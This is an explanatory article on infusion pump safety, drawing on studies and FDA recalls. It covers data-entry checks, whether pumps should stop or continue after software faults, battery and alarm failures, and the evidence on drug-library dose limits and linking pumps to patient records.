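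People who do check still miss many errors. Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Now Check Your Input*, asked 33 students to copy six-digit numbers, secretly swapped two digits in some of them, and then showed the students the result and told them to check it. The students corrected only 34 percent of the planted errors. When the "confirm" button stayed locked for three seconds, they corrected 62 percent, and a six-second lock raised this only to 65 percent. If one entry in 100 contains an error, then at these rates about one entry in 150 would still be wrong after a plain confirmation screen, and about one in 260 after a three-second lock.

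Hospital wards may not benefit that much. Gould and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 202 people and locks of up to ten seconds. Participants switched to another window more often when the lock was longer, and the effect on accuracy was much weaker. Nurses have plenty of other tasks to turn to during a pause, and Gould and colleagues stop short of recommending locks for pumps.

People probably confirm wrong doses partly out of habit. Almost every confirmation screen shows the right number, so they learn that pressing the button is safe. Poor wording adds to the problem. The FDA describes a pump that warns that the syringe holds too little for the programmed dose and then asks the user to press "confirm", without making clear whether this accepts the warning or the settings.

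A confirmation screen lets users check that the pump holds the number they intended, so it can expose a bounced key or a lost decimal point. Even a careful reader will miss an error like the one in Edmonton, where the nurse intended to enter 28.8 and would have been reassured to see it on the screen.

To catch such an error, the pump needs information that does not come from the same calculation. In an experiment described in Wiseman's thesis, 24 participants copied prescriptions that listed a volume, a rate and a time, with the volume equal to the rate multiplied by the time. In one version they typed the volume and the rate, and the computer calculated the time for them to compare with the prescription. In the other they typed all three numbers and the computer checked that they agreed. Participants caught 36 percent of their errors when they had to make the comparison themselves, as Wiseman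 and colleagues later reported, while the computer's check caught all of them. The extra typing raised the average time per prescription from 7.6 to 11.1 seconds.

In Edmonton, the order gave the duration. If the pump had required it as an input, it could have calculated that 28.8 mL/h for 96 hours is 2,765 mL, more than twenty times the volume in the bag. The pharmacy had caught an error in the same patient's order this way. A pharmacist had miscalculated the volume of fluorouracil to put in the bag, and a technician noticed because the pharmacy's computer, using the order, had calculated a different volume.

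## When pump software fails mid-infusion, is it safer to stop or continue?

Thimbleby and Cairns wanted devices to reject needless leading zeros. On the Ivenix, a large-volume hospital pump from Fresenius Kabi, such a zero could freeze the pump. If a nurse typed a rate such as 0010 and it exceeded the drug library's limit, pressing "Back" or "OK" put the pump into a "fail-stop alarm state", according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction*. The screen stopped responding, and a nurse who was only changing the rate of a running infusion could interrupt it.

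In November 2025 Fresenius Kabi told hospitals to install new software and to avoid typing two leading zeros until they had. If a pump still froze, staff could restart it, fetch another, or let the fluid run in by gravity while they dealt with the problem. By November 18 the company had reported two serious injuries and no deaths. That count also covers a battery fault in the same software.

Halting makes some sense when software reaches a state its designers did not foresee, because nobody can be sure what it will do next. But a mistyped new rate doesn't make the old rate wrong, so the pump could have rejected the entry and continued at the old rate. The safer response depends on the drug, whether the fault affects the flow, and how soon someone can bring another pump.

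### What a pump can do after a fault

The simplest response is to stop. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025), a case study of the T34 syringe driver, includes a requirement that the pump stop the infusion after any critical error. The study's term for this is "fail-safe", but it is fail-stop behavior.

A rule to stop the pump when something fails also has to work when that failure happens. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) examines a model of a patient-controlled analgesia pump that must give no drug after a power failure. The rule held as long as the nurse followed the normal routine and unplugged the pump only after treatment, but it could fail if someone unplugged the pump earlier.

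Stopping the motor doesn't always stop the drug either. The bag hangs above the patient, and in many pumps only the mechanism pinching the tube holds the fluid back. If a nurse opens the door to move the tubing to another pump, gravity can empty the bag into the patient, a hazard known as free flow. If the fluid ran at 520 mL/h, the man prescribed norepinephrine at 26 mL/h would get the drug at twenty times the intended rate. Manufacturers therefore add a clamp that closes when the tubing comes out of the pump. A nurse who wants to use gravity as a fallback when a pump fails, such as when an Ivenix freezes, has to open the line and control the drip by hand.

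A pump can also keep infusing at the last rate. This is a good choice if the fault is in the screen, the keypad or the network connection and the motor still works. It gets riskier with time, because a patient in shock may need a different dose in half an hour, and nobody can enter it.

A pump can also drop to a minimal rate, such as the keep-vein-open rate. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements* (2024) describes the Open PCA Pump, a research design for an analgesia pump, which does this after certain alarms. For norepinephrine, this is nearly the same as stopping, but a patient on an opioid still receives a dose, since 1 mL/h of morphine at 1 mg/mL delivers 1 mg every hour. A minimal rate suits antibiotics and plain fluids better, because the patient can go without them for a while but may suffer if staff have to find a new vein.

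The last option is to switch to a second device. This is the only one of the four that can keep the right dose flowing when the first pump's motor fails. It requires a spare pump already loaded with the drug and a way to change over without interrupting the infusion.

### How quickly an interruption does harm

The body clears blood-pressure drugs within minutes. A drug's half-life is the time it takes for its level in the blood to fall by half. This is two to three minutes for norepinephrine, three for epinephrine, two for dobutamine, and one to two for dopamine, according to *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times* (Waterson and Bedner, 2019).

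If norepinephrine has a half-life of two and a half minutes and declines at a steady proportional rate, 76 percent of the original level remains one minute after the infusion stops, 33 percent after four minutes and 6 percent after ten. Morphine's half-life is two to three hours, so a ten-minute stop lowers its level by only about 5 percent.

The best clinical evidence comes from a milder interruption, the routine syringe changes in intensive care, because no ethics committee would let researchers stop norepinephrine in patients who depend on it. The syringes hold only about 50 or 60 mL, so nurses have to replace them regularly, often several times a day, and each change can briefly disturb the flow.

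*Changeovers of vasoactive drug infusion pumps* (Argaud, Cour and colleagues, 2007) describes 913 changeovers in a French intensive care unit. For three months, nurses used whatever method they liked. They then trained in a standard method, which was to load a second pump, run it until a drop appeared at the end of the line, set it to the same rate as the first, and turn a three-way tap from the old line to the new one.

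The researchers counted an incident if, within 15 minutes, systolic blood pressure changed by more than 20 mmHg, heart rate changed by more than 20 beats a minute, or the heart's rhythm became abnormal. Incidents followed 18 percent of changeovers before the training and 6 percent afterwards. Part of this drop could be because nurses handled more dobutamine in the second period, and dobutamine caused fewer incidents than norepinephrine. But the rate for norepinephrine alone fell from 22 to 10 percent.

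Automating the switch seems to help further. *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults* (Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues, 2015) compared the same manual method with a workstation that starts the second syringe as the first runs out. Mean blood pressure fell by at least 20 percent after 12.4 percent of manual changeovers and 5.5 percent of automatic ones. The trial was small, and after 36 patients the researchers stopped randomizing and put everyone else in the automatic group. The most dangerous outcome, a mean pressure below 50 mmHg, was almost equally common with both methods, following 4.7 percent of manual changeovers and 4.1 percent of automatic ones.

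Even automatic changeovers can destabilize blood pressure. *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps* (Cour, Bénet and colleagues, 2016) followed 764 of them. After 15 percent of the changeovers, mean pressure changed by more than 25 percent, and in nearly three-quarters of these cases it rose. Half of the incidents came from the small share of changeovers in which the new syringe held a different concentration. If the new solution is half as strong, the pump runs twice as fast to keep the dose constant, so for a while it pushes the old, stronger drug left in the tubing at double speed.

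None of these studies shows how many patients die or suffer lasting injury from an interruption. Cour and colleagues attributed no cardiac arrest to a changeover, but they say their study, the largest of these, was too small to detect an effect on patients' outcomes.

These were also planned changes, made by trained staff with the second pump ready. An unplanned failure is probably worse, because the interruption lasts until someone notices, finds a pump and programs it. Even then, the replacement may not deliver anything at first. Argaud and colleagues cite start-up delays of up to 30 minutes, caused by slack in a new syringe. A nurse replacing a failed pump therefore needs to prime the new line and, if possible, use the same concentration.

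### An illustrative calculation

When a pump detects a fault, it usually can't tell for certain whether the patient is getting the wrong dose. If *p* is the probability that the dose is wrong, the expected harm from each choice is roughly:

continuing = *p* × harm from a wrong dose

stopping = harm from an interruption

Stopping causes an interruption whether or not the fault is real, so *p* doesn't appear in the second line. Stopping is the better choice when *p* is greater than the harm from an interruption divided by the harm from a wrong dose.

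The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works, and they assume that help takes ten minutes to arrive. Interrupting the opioid seriously harms 1 in 10,000 patients, and a wrong dose seriously harms 500 in 10,000. Interrupting the blood-pressure drug seriously harms 1,000 in 10,000, and a wrong dose seriously harms 2,000 in 10,000.

| Drug | Probability that the dose is wrong | Patients harmed per 10,000 if the pump stops | Patients harmed per 10,000 if it continues |
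|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid | 5% | 1 | 25 |
| Opioid | 80% | 1 | 400 |
| Blood-pressure drug | 5% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Blood-pressure drug | 80% | 1,000 | 1,600 |

With these numbers, a pump delivering an opioid should stop if there is more than a 0.2 percent chance that the dose is wrong. For norepinephrine, the blood-pressure drug, the threshold is 50 percent. A frozen screen would rarely justify stopping norepinephrine, but a sensor showing the motor running at ten times the set speed would.

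The figures are debatable and would vary from patient to patient, but the gap between the two thresholds would remain large even if the assumptions changed a lot. If the harm from interrupting the opioid were ten times greater, its threshold would still be only 2 percent.

The safer choice also depends on how quickly a nurse can respond. By the same half-life arithmetic, running norepinephrine ten times too fast more than triples the level in the blood within a minute, while stopping it leaves about three-quarters of the original level after a minute. Stopping is therefore less dangerous than it appears from the table if a nurse is at the bedside with a second pump ready, but the case for continuing is stronger if the nurse is in another room with the door closed.

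A hospital pump could often treat the two drugs differently, because it has the drug's name once the nurse has picked it from the library. A hospital could store a fault response in the library next to each drug's dose limits. This would not cover every infusion, because a pump running without its dose-checking software doesn't have the drug's name, and in Waterson and Bedner's data, staff had switched that software on for only 67 percent of infusions.

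### When the screen freezes and the drug keeps flowing

BD's 2020 instructions for its Alaris pumps made a similar distinction. BD recalled the pumps that February for five problems. The recall covered 774,000 devices in the United States, and the five problems together accounted for 55 reported injuries and one death, according to MedWrench's *Becton Dickinson (BD) CareFusion 303 Inc. Recalls Alaris System Infusion Pumps* (2020).

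An error shown on the screen as System Error 255 left staff unable to change the settings. For patients on a critical drug, the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall BD Alaris System with Guardrails Suite MX* (2020) instructed staff to let the infusion continue while they got a replacement, if one was readily available. Otherwise, they were to restart and reprogram the control unit. That unit programs and powers several pumping modules, so restarting it may interrupt several drugs at once.

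BD gave similar advice in August 2020 about keys that stuck or stopped responding on 264,746 pump modules. Staff were to continue a critical infusion until it was safe to replace the module. In an emergency, according to the FDA's *Becton Dickinson CareFusion 303, Inc. Recalls Alaris™ System Pump Module*, they could close the roller clamp, a small plastic wheel that squeezes the tube shut. BD had received 976 complaints and no reports of injury. The lack of reported injuries fits the idea that a running pump with a dead keypad is usually manageable, but it doesn't prove that continuing was safe.

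This approach depends on the clamp, because a pump that keeps running after a fault is acceptable only if someone can stop it without using the part that failed. Someone also has to notice if the dose is wrong. Intensive care staff usually monitor the blood pressure of a patient on norepinephrine continuously, so they soon notice an error. A patient receiving morphine on an ordinary ward may have nobody watching, which is another reason to stop an opioid sooner.

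In July 2025, ICU Medical faced a screen-freezing problem on a different pump, the Plum Duo. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* describes two sequences of programming steps and alarms that could make the screen unresponsive. The FDA warned of interrupted treatment and over-delivery, which is a risk if the motor keeps running and nobody can lower the rate. The company had no reports of injuries.

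ICU Medical told hospitals to quarantine the pumps until it had a patch, unless doing so would harm patients by leaving too few pumps. It told hospitals that kept using them to read the "confirm stop" message carefully, to avoid stopping an infusion by accident, and to replace any pump that froze. Hospitals therefore had to decide whether to stop or continue using whole fleets of pumps, and using a pump with a rare software fault may be safer than having no pump.

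The Ivenix also had a fault of this kind. In August 2024 Fresenius Kabi reported that the pump's screen could freeze while the infusion continued, according to an earlier FDA notice also titled *Infusion Pump Software Correction*. Restarting the pump could fix the screen and would interrupt the infusion only for as long as the restart took. The nurse could choose when to restart and have a second pump running first, whereas a pump that halts by itself interrupts the infusion before anyone has prepared for it.

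### How a pump detects its own faults

Frozen software can't report that it has frozen, so designers detect the failure with separate hardware, such as a watchdog timer, which counts down to zero unless the software keeps resetting it. For example, the software might have to reset a one-second timer every half second. If it gets stuck in a loop, the timer runs out, and the hardware restarts the processor, cuts power to the motor or sounds an alarm.

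A watchdog timer detects that software has stopped running, but not that it is calculating the wrong dose. It can even miss a freeze, because the part of the program that handles the screen can hang indefinitely while the part that drives the motor keeps resetting the timer. Designers can prevent this by having the software reset the timer only after every important part of the program has signaled that it is still running.

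Designers still have to decide what the pump does when the timer runs out. If the pump stored the last rate correctly, it could restart and resume that rate within seconds, which would suit norepinephrine. But if the same fault occurs after every restart, the pump will keep starting and stopping. A sensible design allows a few restarts and then changes its response.

An independent safety processor can catch errors that a watchdog misses. The main processor commands the motor, while a second one uses its own sensor to measure how fast the motor turns. If the measured speed differs from the commanded speed by more than a set amount, the second processor can cut the power. Designers include such checks partly because, under safety standards, a pump should remain safe after any single fault.

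With only two processors, however, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. The sensor may have failed while the motor still works. Aircraft often have three or more computers so that the majority can overrule a faulty one and the system can keep running. A pump with two processors has a good way to detect faults but usually no good way to continue after one, which helps explain why so many designs stop.

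Some faults escape all the checks. *Soundless Trouble*, a case report, describes two patients whose low blood pressure did not respond to treatment until doctors inspected the pumps. One was a 53-year-old woman with septic shock whose pressure swung between 90/50 and 200/140 within seconds. Her pump was calibrated and fully charged, with its alarm limits at the minimum, and the staff first checked the line that measured her blood pressure.

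### Batteries and staged warnings

A pump can continue an infusion only while it has power. An Ivenix pump running on its battery normally gives warnings when 30, 15, 5 and 1 minutes are left. The first warning leaves time to find an outlet or bring another pump, and the last ones are there in case nobody has responded.

These warnings depend on an estimate of the remaining charge. The November 2025 recall covered software that could get the estimate wrong after long periods on battery power, so that a pump shut down without the usual warnings. The FDA noted that heavily used batteries were more susceptible. The notice doesn't explain the error, but battery age can cause one. If a new battery lasts eight hours and an old one lasts five, software that still uses the eight-hour figure will estimate that three hours remain when the old battery dies, and the pump will shut down without warning.

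Alaris pumps had a similar problem. One of the five faults in the 2020 recall was a software error that could keep the low-battery alarm from sounding before the infusion stopped. BD had already written to customers in November 2016 about pumps whose batteries ran out, stopping every channel, without a low-battery alarm. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Alaris* (2017) gives the cause of that earlier recall, which covered 613,800 units, as "use error". It is odd that the same alarm later needed a software fix if users were to blame in 2016, though the two recalls may involve different faults with the same symptom. Hospitals had to wait for the fix until July 2021, almost a year and a half after the second recall began.

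Tandem's t:connect app lets people view and partly control their t:slim X2 insulin pump from an iPhone. Version 2.7 could crash repeatedly because the phone's operating system relaunched it after each crash. Each cycle increased Bluetooth traffic with the pump, draining its battery until the pump shut off and stopped delivering insulin, according to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*. By April 15, 2024, there were 224 reported injuries and no deaths.

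Relaunching a crashed app is normally helpful, and the pump was working as intended. But insulin delivery and the phone connection shared one battery, and nothing stopped the connection, the less important function, from draining it. A pump could block new connections once its charge fell below a certain level. The Ivenix software corrected in August 2024 had a related weakness, because a pump that repeatedly failed to get a network address from the hospital's server could stop working completely.

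Tandem advised users to charge the pump before going to sleep and to carry backup insulin supplies. A low-battery alarm gives someone who is awake plenty of time to respond, but someone who sleeps through it may go without insulin for hours.

### Why staff respond slowly to alarms

When a pump stops, the patient's safety depends on how quickly someone responds to the alarm. Waterson and Bedner, who worked for BD, analyzed the logs of 1,183 of the company's pumps in Europe. They found an average of 4.5 alarms per infusion in critical care and 8.61 in children's intensive care, compared with 1.39 across whole hospitals.

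Frequent alarms lead to alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly because most alarms are false or unimportant. On the pumps in the study, the alarm for a blocked line sounded the same whether the drug was an antibiotic or epinephrine, so a nurse caring for several patients had to look at the pump to find out which drug was affected.

The mean and median response times for interrupted blood-pressure drugs were generally shorter than the drugs' half-lives, but a patient loses half the drug in one half-life. Many responses were much slower. An earlier study that Waterson and Bedner cite found that about 3 percent of pump alarms went unanswered for more than four minutes, by which time a patient would have about a third of the norepinephrine left.

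Setting alarm priority by drug would be better than making every alarm louder or more urgent. Another fault in the 2020 Alaris recall was that the pump gave only a medium-priority alarm when an infusion ended and it dropped to the keep-vein-open rate, so staff could miss that treatment was over. BD told staff to turn up the volume. A louder alarm helps when norepinephrine runs out, but it also adds noise whenever a bag of antibiotics does.

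False alarms can also interrupt treatment, as those on the Tandem Mobi did. In newborn intensive care, blocked lines and veins account for 55 percent of all infusion pump alarms, according to *Determinants of Intravenous Infusion Longevity and Infusion Failure*. West and colleagues (2025) found 112,875 alarms for blockages above the pump in a large health system over six months, against 389,604 infusion starts (abstract in IVTeam's *Principles of infusion pump safety*). Some of these blockages were presumably real, but the investigation led to a national recall and the removal of malfunctioning pumps.

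When a pump stops for a real blockage, the patient can still get an overdose, because the fluid trapped under pressure rushes in once the nurse clears the line. To reduce this extra dose, some of the syringe pumps that Waterson and Bedner studied pull the plunger back briefly after an occlusion alarm.

How staff respond to alarms can expose further faults. In early 2025 the FDA warned that pausing the sound of an Ivenix pump's alarm 70 or more times during one alarm condition would leave the pump unable to work. Few programmers would expect so many presses, but a nurse who can't fix the cause of an alarm may well keep silencing it. Hospitals were to restart pumps that alarmed frequently, when treatment allowed, until they had new software.

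### Repairs that stop pumps

Version 5.10.2 of the Ivenix pump's software fixed the "0010" freeze and the missing battery warnings but introduced another battery fault. A pump could report a false battery health, typically 69 percent, and sound a "Battery Extremely Low" alarm. It would then shut down within five minutes unless someone plugged it in, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* for that version. Fresenius Kabi had reported no serious injuries by April 30, 2026. The company had told hospitals to replace both batteries at 70 percent health, so the false figure could also have led them to throw out good ones.

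Shutting down because of a low-battery warning is questionable, at least for a drug like norepinephrine. Continuing to run avoids the interruption if the warning is false, and delays it a little if the battery really is almost empty. A pump could keep running and sounding the alarm until the power failed, provided the tube stayed pinched when it did.

Hospitals were to keep the pumps plugged in at all times and plan how to reach an outlet whenever they moved a patient. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall LVP software of the Ivenix Infusion System (IIS)* (2026), a registered nurse was to accompany any patient on a critical or short-acting drug. Reverting to the previous version would have brought back the faults the update had fixed.

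This was the fifth software correction in a little over two years.

| Letter or alert | Ivenix software affected | Example of a fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 5.8.0 | Several unspecified faults | 5.9.1 |
| August 2024 | 5.9.1 and earlier | Pump fails after repeated attempts to get a network address | 5.9.2 |
| Early 2025 | 5.9.2 and earlier | Silencing an alarm 70 times disables the pump | 5.10 |
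| November 2025 | 5.10.1 and earlier | "0010" freezes the pump | 5.10.2 |
| April 2026 | 5.10.2 | False battery reading shuts the pump down | Expected July 2026 |

The first row comes from the FDA's *Fresenius Kabi USA, LLC Recalls Ivenix Infusion Pump LVP Software*. There is evidence that the previous repair caused the last fault in the list, but not that repairs caused the others. Three of the other corrections also cover earlier versions, so at least some of those faults had probably existed for a while before anyone found them.

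In some versions of the software for Medtronic's MiniMed 780G insulin pump, the pump could detect an unexpected condition, stop the insulin and restart. Delivery then stayed off until the user followed a series of prompts, according to Medtronic's *MiniMed™ 780G Insulin Pump 6.62 Software Update* (2026). The company released an update to fix this, but if people installed it while wearing an Instinct glucose sensor, a safety check could later stop the insulin permanently and leave the pump unusable.

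By February 5, 2026, Medtronic had received 119 complaints about the original fault, none involving a serious adverse event. It had also received 141 about the permanent stop that came with the repair, including one case of major harm that the company could not confirm was caused by the stop. Without the number of users in each group, these counts don't show which fault was more common, but the permanent stop was worse for anyone it affected because a restart could not clear it.

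A repair can also fail. Tandem told users in March 2024 to install version 2.7.1 of its app, but in August it warned that their pumps might still be losing charge. It released version 2.8.2 on August 20. In October it told users to delete the app and reinstall it with that version, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024). That was eight months after the faulty version was released.

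Releasing updates in stages would limit the damage. Tandem distributed 85,863 copies of version 2.7 in about a month, with roughly one reported injury for every 380 copies. At the same rate, an initial release to 1,000 users would have led to two or three injuries. So few might not have stood out, but many more users would probably have noticed their batteries running down, and Tandem could have checked for that before sending the app to everyone else.

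## Do built-in dose limits prevent harm?

The main safeguard against a wrongly programmed dose is the pump's drug library, which contains dose limits. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey showing that nearly 90 percent of US hospitals used pumps with drug libraries by 2018. These limits probably stop some rare, very large overdoses. It is much less certain that they reduce the number of patients harmed, because most studies have counted errors or alerts, not injuries.

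### How the pump checks an entry

Heparin prevents blood clots. Too much can cause bleeding, and too little can let a clot grow. Suppose a doctor orders 1,300 units an hour from a bag containing 100 units per mL, which requires a flow rate of 13 mL/h. The nurse selects the type of ward, then heparin and its concentration, and enters the dose. The software compares the dose with the hospital's limits for heparin on that type of ward. In this example, the soft limits are 500 and 2,000 units an hour, and the hard limit is 4,000.

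| What goes wrong | Units per hour entered | Flow (mL/h) | What the pump does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,300 | 13 | Starts |
| Extra zero | 13,000 | 130 | Refuses to start |
| First two digits swapped | 3,100 | 31 | Warns, but the nurse can override |
| Missing zero | 130 | 1.3 | Warns, but the nurse can override |
| Nurse reads the 3 as an 8 | 1,800 | 18 | Starts without a warning |
| Doctor has since cut the dose to 900 | 1,300 | 13 | Starts without a warning |
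| The order was for the patient in the next bed | 1,300 | 13 | Starts without a warning |

Some pumps also warn about large changes to a running infusion. If the hospital sets this alert at 50 percent, a nurse who raises the heparin from 1,300 to 2,000 units an hour gets a warning, even though the new dose is within the limits.

The software can't catch the last three errors because it doesn't have the order or the patient's identity, so it can check only whether the dose would be plausible for some patient on that ward. Tighter limits would catch more errors, but a soft limit of 1,500 units would also produce a warning for every patient who needs 1,600.

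The software also cannot check what is in the bag. If the nurse hangs heparin but selects plain saline from the list, the pump applies the limits for saline. A typical saline rate of 125 mL/h would then deliver 12,500 units of heparin an hour, almost ten times the order, without any warning.

*Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* cites an estimate that dose limits alone can prevent only 28 percent of errors with intravenous drugs. The review partly disputes this because showing drug names in full and in large letters may help nurses notice that they have picked the wrong drug. In that case the display, rather than the dose limit, prevents the error.

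Limits work best against errors of tenfold or more. A suitable hard limit might have prevented the fatal fluorouracil overdose in Edmonton, where the pump had none.

### What happened when researchers switched the checks off

Rothschild and colleagues (2005) ran the most direct test, in *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps*. They switched the checks on for some periods and off for others in a hospital's cardiac surgery units, which treated 744 patients during the trial. There were 2.41 serious medication errors per 100 days of pump use with the checks on and 2.03 with them off, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial found no benefit from the checks as nurses used them. One possible reason is that nurses bypassed the pumps' drug library, which the checks depend on, for about a quarter of infusions.

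On one day in January 2003, pharmacists and nurses at a 725-bed Chicago hospital checked 426 running infusions at the bedside against the doctors' orders. They found 389 errors, but many of these were missing wristbands or labels without a flow rate. Wrong rates accounted for 37, and only three of those came from mistakes in programming the pump. The team judged that dose limits would have prevented only one of the 389 errors, a heparin infusion running at 200 units an hour instead of 1,300.

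Two larger surveys followed. *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps* (Schnock, Dykes and colleagues, 2017) covered ten US hospitals, and *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (Lyons, Furniss and colleagues, 2018) covered 16 English hospital trusts. All three teams graded errors from A to I, where I is an error likely to kill. The last column of the table counts errors graded D or worse, meaning the patient would have needed at least extra monitoring or treatment to prevent harm.

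| Survey | Infusions | With any error | With an error that could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, one hospital | 426 | 67% | 3.8% |
| Schnock and colleagues, ten US hospitals | 1,164 | 60% | 0.4% |
| Lyons and colleagues, 16 English trusts | 2,008 | 11.5% | 1.1% |

The share of infusions with any error depends mostly on what the researchers counted as an error. Schnock and colleagues included violations of hospital policy, such as a badly labeled line. Lyons and colleagues counted minor or deliberate departures from the rules separately, as "discrepancies", and found them in 53 percent of infusions. The last column is more informative, but it is based on small numbers: five potentially harmful errors in the ten American hospitals and 23 in the English trusts. The observers thought none of the 23 were likely to prolong a hospital stay or cause lasting harm.

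Only some of the English hospitals used smart pumps, so Lyons and colleagues could compare error rates with and without them. They found errors in 10.3 percent of 640 infusions on smart pumps and 10.8 percent of 1,202 on other pumps, no real difference. But the drug library had no suitable entry for a third of the smart-pump infusions, and staff used it for only 356 of the 640, so the software checked little more than half.

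The survey was also too small to show whether limits prevent the errors they are best at catching. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports that hard limits in a newborn intensive care unit stopped 160 entries in about 370,000 infusion starts, or roughly one in 2,300. At that rate, 640 infusions would probably include no such entries.

Some of the newborn unit's 160 entries were 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. Nurses had programmed several dangerous drugs, including fentanyl, morphine and insulin, at 5 to 24 times the maximum. The researchers examined 20 of the 160 entries in detail and found that 15 were real errors. In the other five, nurses had probably raised the rate on purpose to fill new tubing faster. At least one of the real errors would very likely have hurt a baby, although a nurse might have noticed some of them in time. I think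 this is the best evidence for limits, even though there was no comparison group.

Other favorable results are harder to interpret. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* cites a 70 percent fall in reported infusion errors, but staff may report errors less often for many reasons. *Evolution of Intravenous Medication Errors and Preventive Systemic Defenses in Hospital Settings* (Kuitunen, Airaksinen and Holmström, 2024) describes an analysis in which smart pumps halved the risk of programming errors for insulin infusions in intensive care, but that analysis combined only two studies.

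In *A review of human factors and infusion pumps*, Herrero, Cano and colleagues (2025) call the evidence conflicting. They cite an English analysis of about 1.5 million infusions, which estimated that pumps with dose limits prevent errors in almost 1 of every 1,000 admissions. At that rate, a hospital with 50,000 admissions a year would avoid nearly 50 errors, some of which might have been serious. That benefit is worthwhile, but bedside surveys of one or two thousand infusions could easily miss it.

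Lyons and colleagues found the highest error rate, 21.5 percent, in infusions that ran without a pump. These made up only 8 percent of infusions but accounted for 8 of the 12 most serious rate errors. Putting more of these infusions on ordinary pumps may help patients sooner than buying smart pumps.

### Why nurses bypass the library

A dose limit can't help if the nurse runs the infusion without using the pump's drug library. Herrero and colleagues report that staff use the checking software for 45 to 80 percent of infusions, and *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* gives about 65 to 80 percent for the first year after hospitals introduce it. The newborn unit reached 87 percent.

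Missing entries are a common reason staff bypass the library. When nurses in the newborn unit did so, it was often because the library had too few of the fluids they were giving. In the English hospitals, staff used the library 84 percent of the time when it had a suitable entry. Adding the missing entries therefore seems a better first step than telling nurses to follow the rules.

Hospitals have tried other remedies too. One large health system in the American Midwest tracked drug library use with automated reports and assigned one nurse to oversee it (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023, *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*). Schnock and colleagues returned to nine hospitals with a package of safety measures. Errors fell overall, but the rate of potentially harmful errors did not change, according to the abstract on IVTeam.

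### Why nurses override the alerts

Even when nurses use the library, they dismiss most of its warnings. Souza and colleagues, who all work for the pump manufacturer Baxter, analyzed 13.7 million infusions on one type of pump at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Nurses used the library for 96 percent of infusions and got about one alert for every three infusions. They overrode 93 percent of the soft-limit alerts and 98 percent of the alerts about large changes in rate. Override rates were not noticeably lower at institutions where nurses used the library more.

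Many of these overrides were probably correct. An intensive care nurse often has to raise a dose quickly, and the pump then warns about a change the nurse intended. The logs don't record why a nurse dismissed an alert, so nobody can tell from them how many overrides were mistakes. Even when an override is correct, frequent needless warnings can cause the same fatigue as false alarms.

A few patients can cause most of the alerts. In one month at the newborn unit, a single baby accounted for 75 percent of them, including all 415 for the painkiller hydromorphone. The staff caring for that baby had already decided the high dose was right, so the repeated warnings gave them no new information. A pump could record that decision and stop repeating the alert until the dose rose further.

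Souza and colleagues also counted "good catches", which are alerts after which the nurse changed the program. There was roughly one for every 30 infusions with the checks on, and 68 percent of them came from hard limits. Hard limits look very effective here partly because of the definition. A nurse can't override a hard limit, so every hard-limit alert counted as a catch, even though the nurse could have switched off the checks and run the same dose. Soft limits offer a fairer test because nurses could ignore them. Nurses changed the program after about 81,000 of 1.26 million soft-limit alerts, or 6 percent.

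Replacing soft limits with hard ones would prevent the overrides, but some patients need unusual doses. If a hard limit blocks a dose that the doctor wants, the nurse may run it as a basic infusion, and the pump won't check that dose or any later changes to it. Hard limits therefore make the most sense at doses that no patient on the ward should get. For heparin, a hard limit of 4,000 units would still stop the extra zero, and few nurses would have a good reason to get around it.

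### Programming the pump from the order

Hospitals can also link their pumps to the electronic record. The nurse typically scans the patient's wristband, the bag and the pump, and the system sends the drug, dose and rate from the order to the pump. The nurse checks these and presses start. This can prevent errors that dose limits miss, such as entering 1,800 units instead of 1,300, because the number comes straight from the order.

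*The Impact of Smart Pump Interoperability on Errors in Intravenous Infusion Administrations* (Skog, Rafie and colleagues, 2022) compared two sets of infusions at three San Diego hospitals: 350 from before the hospitals linked their pumps and 367 from about a year later. The pump manufacturer BD funded the study.

| Errors per 100 infusions | Before | After | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
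| All errors | 114.6 | 96.5 | Unlikely (p = 0.02) |
| Errors in giving the drug | 41.1 | 32.4 | Quite possibly (p = 0.12) |
| Errors with high-risk drugs | 12.8 | 6.8 | Unlikely (p = 0.01) |
| Expired drugs | 3.1 | 0.5 | Unlikely (p = 0.02) |

The fall in errors with high-risk drugs is encouraging, but errors involving expired drugs also fell (last row). Linking a pump to the record doesn't keep expired drugs off the ward, so something else must have improved as well. The hospitals had also retrained their staff and revised their drug libraries, and either could account for part of the other improvements. Potentially harmful errors went from one to none, which is too few to support any conclusion.

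In the second period, nurses still programmed 30 percent of the infusions by hand, and these had a much higher error rate. Some of that difference is built into the comparison. If a nurse forgets to give a drug or gives one without an order, the system has no order to send, and an infusion that bypasses the library is by definition programmed by hand. After removing those three kinds of error, 23 errors remain in each group, or about 21 per 100 infusions programmed by hand and 9 per 100 programmed from the order. The difference is still large, but nurses were not assigned to one method or the other, and they may have programmed the harder cases by hand.

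The link did not stop nurses from choosing the wrong library entry, which happened nine times before the change and ten times after. In seven of the ten later cases, the nurse had programmed the pump from the order. Skog and colleagues explain that nurses still had to pick the entry by hand, and that some drugs have several entries, one for each use.

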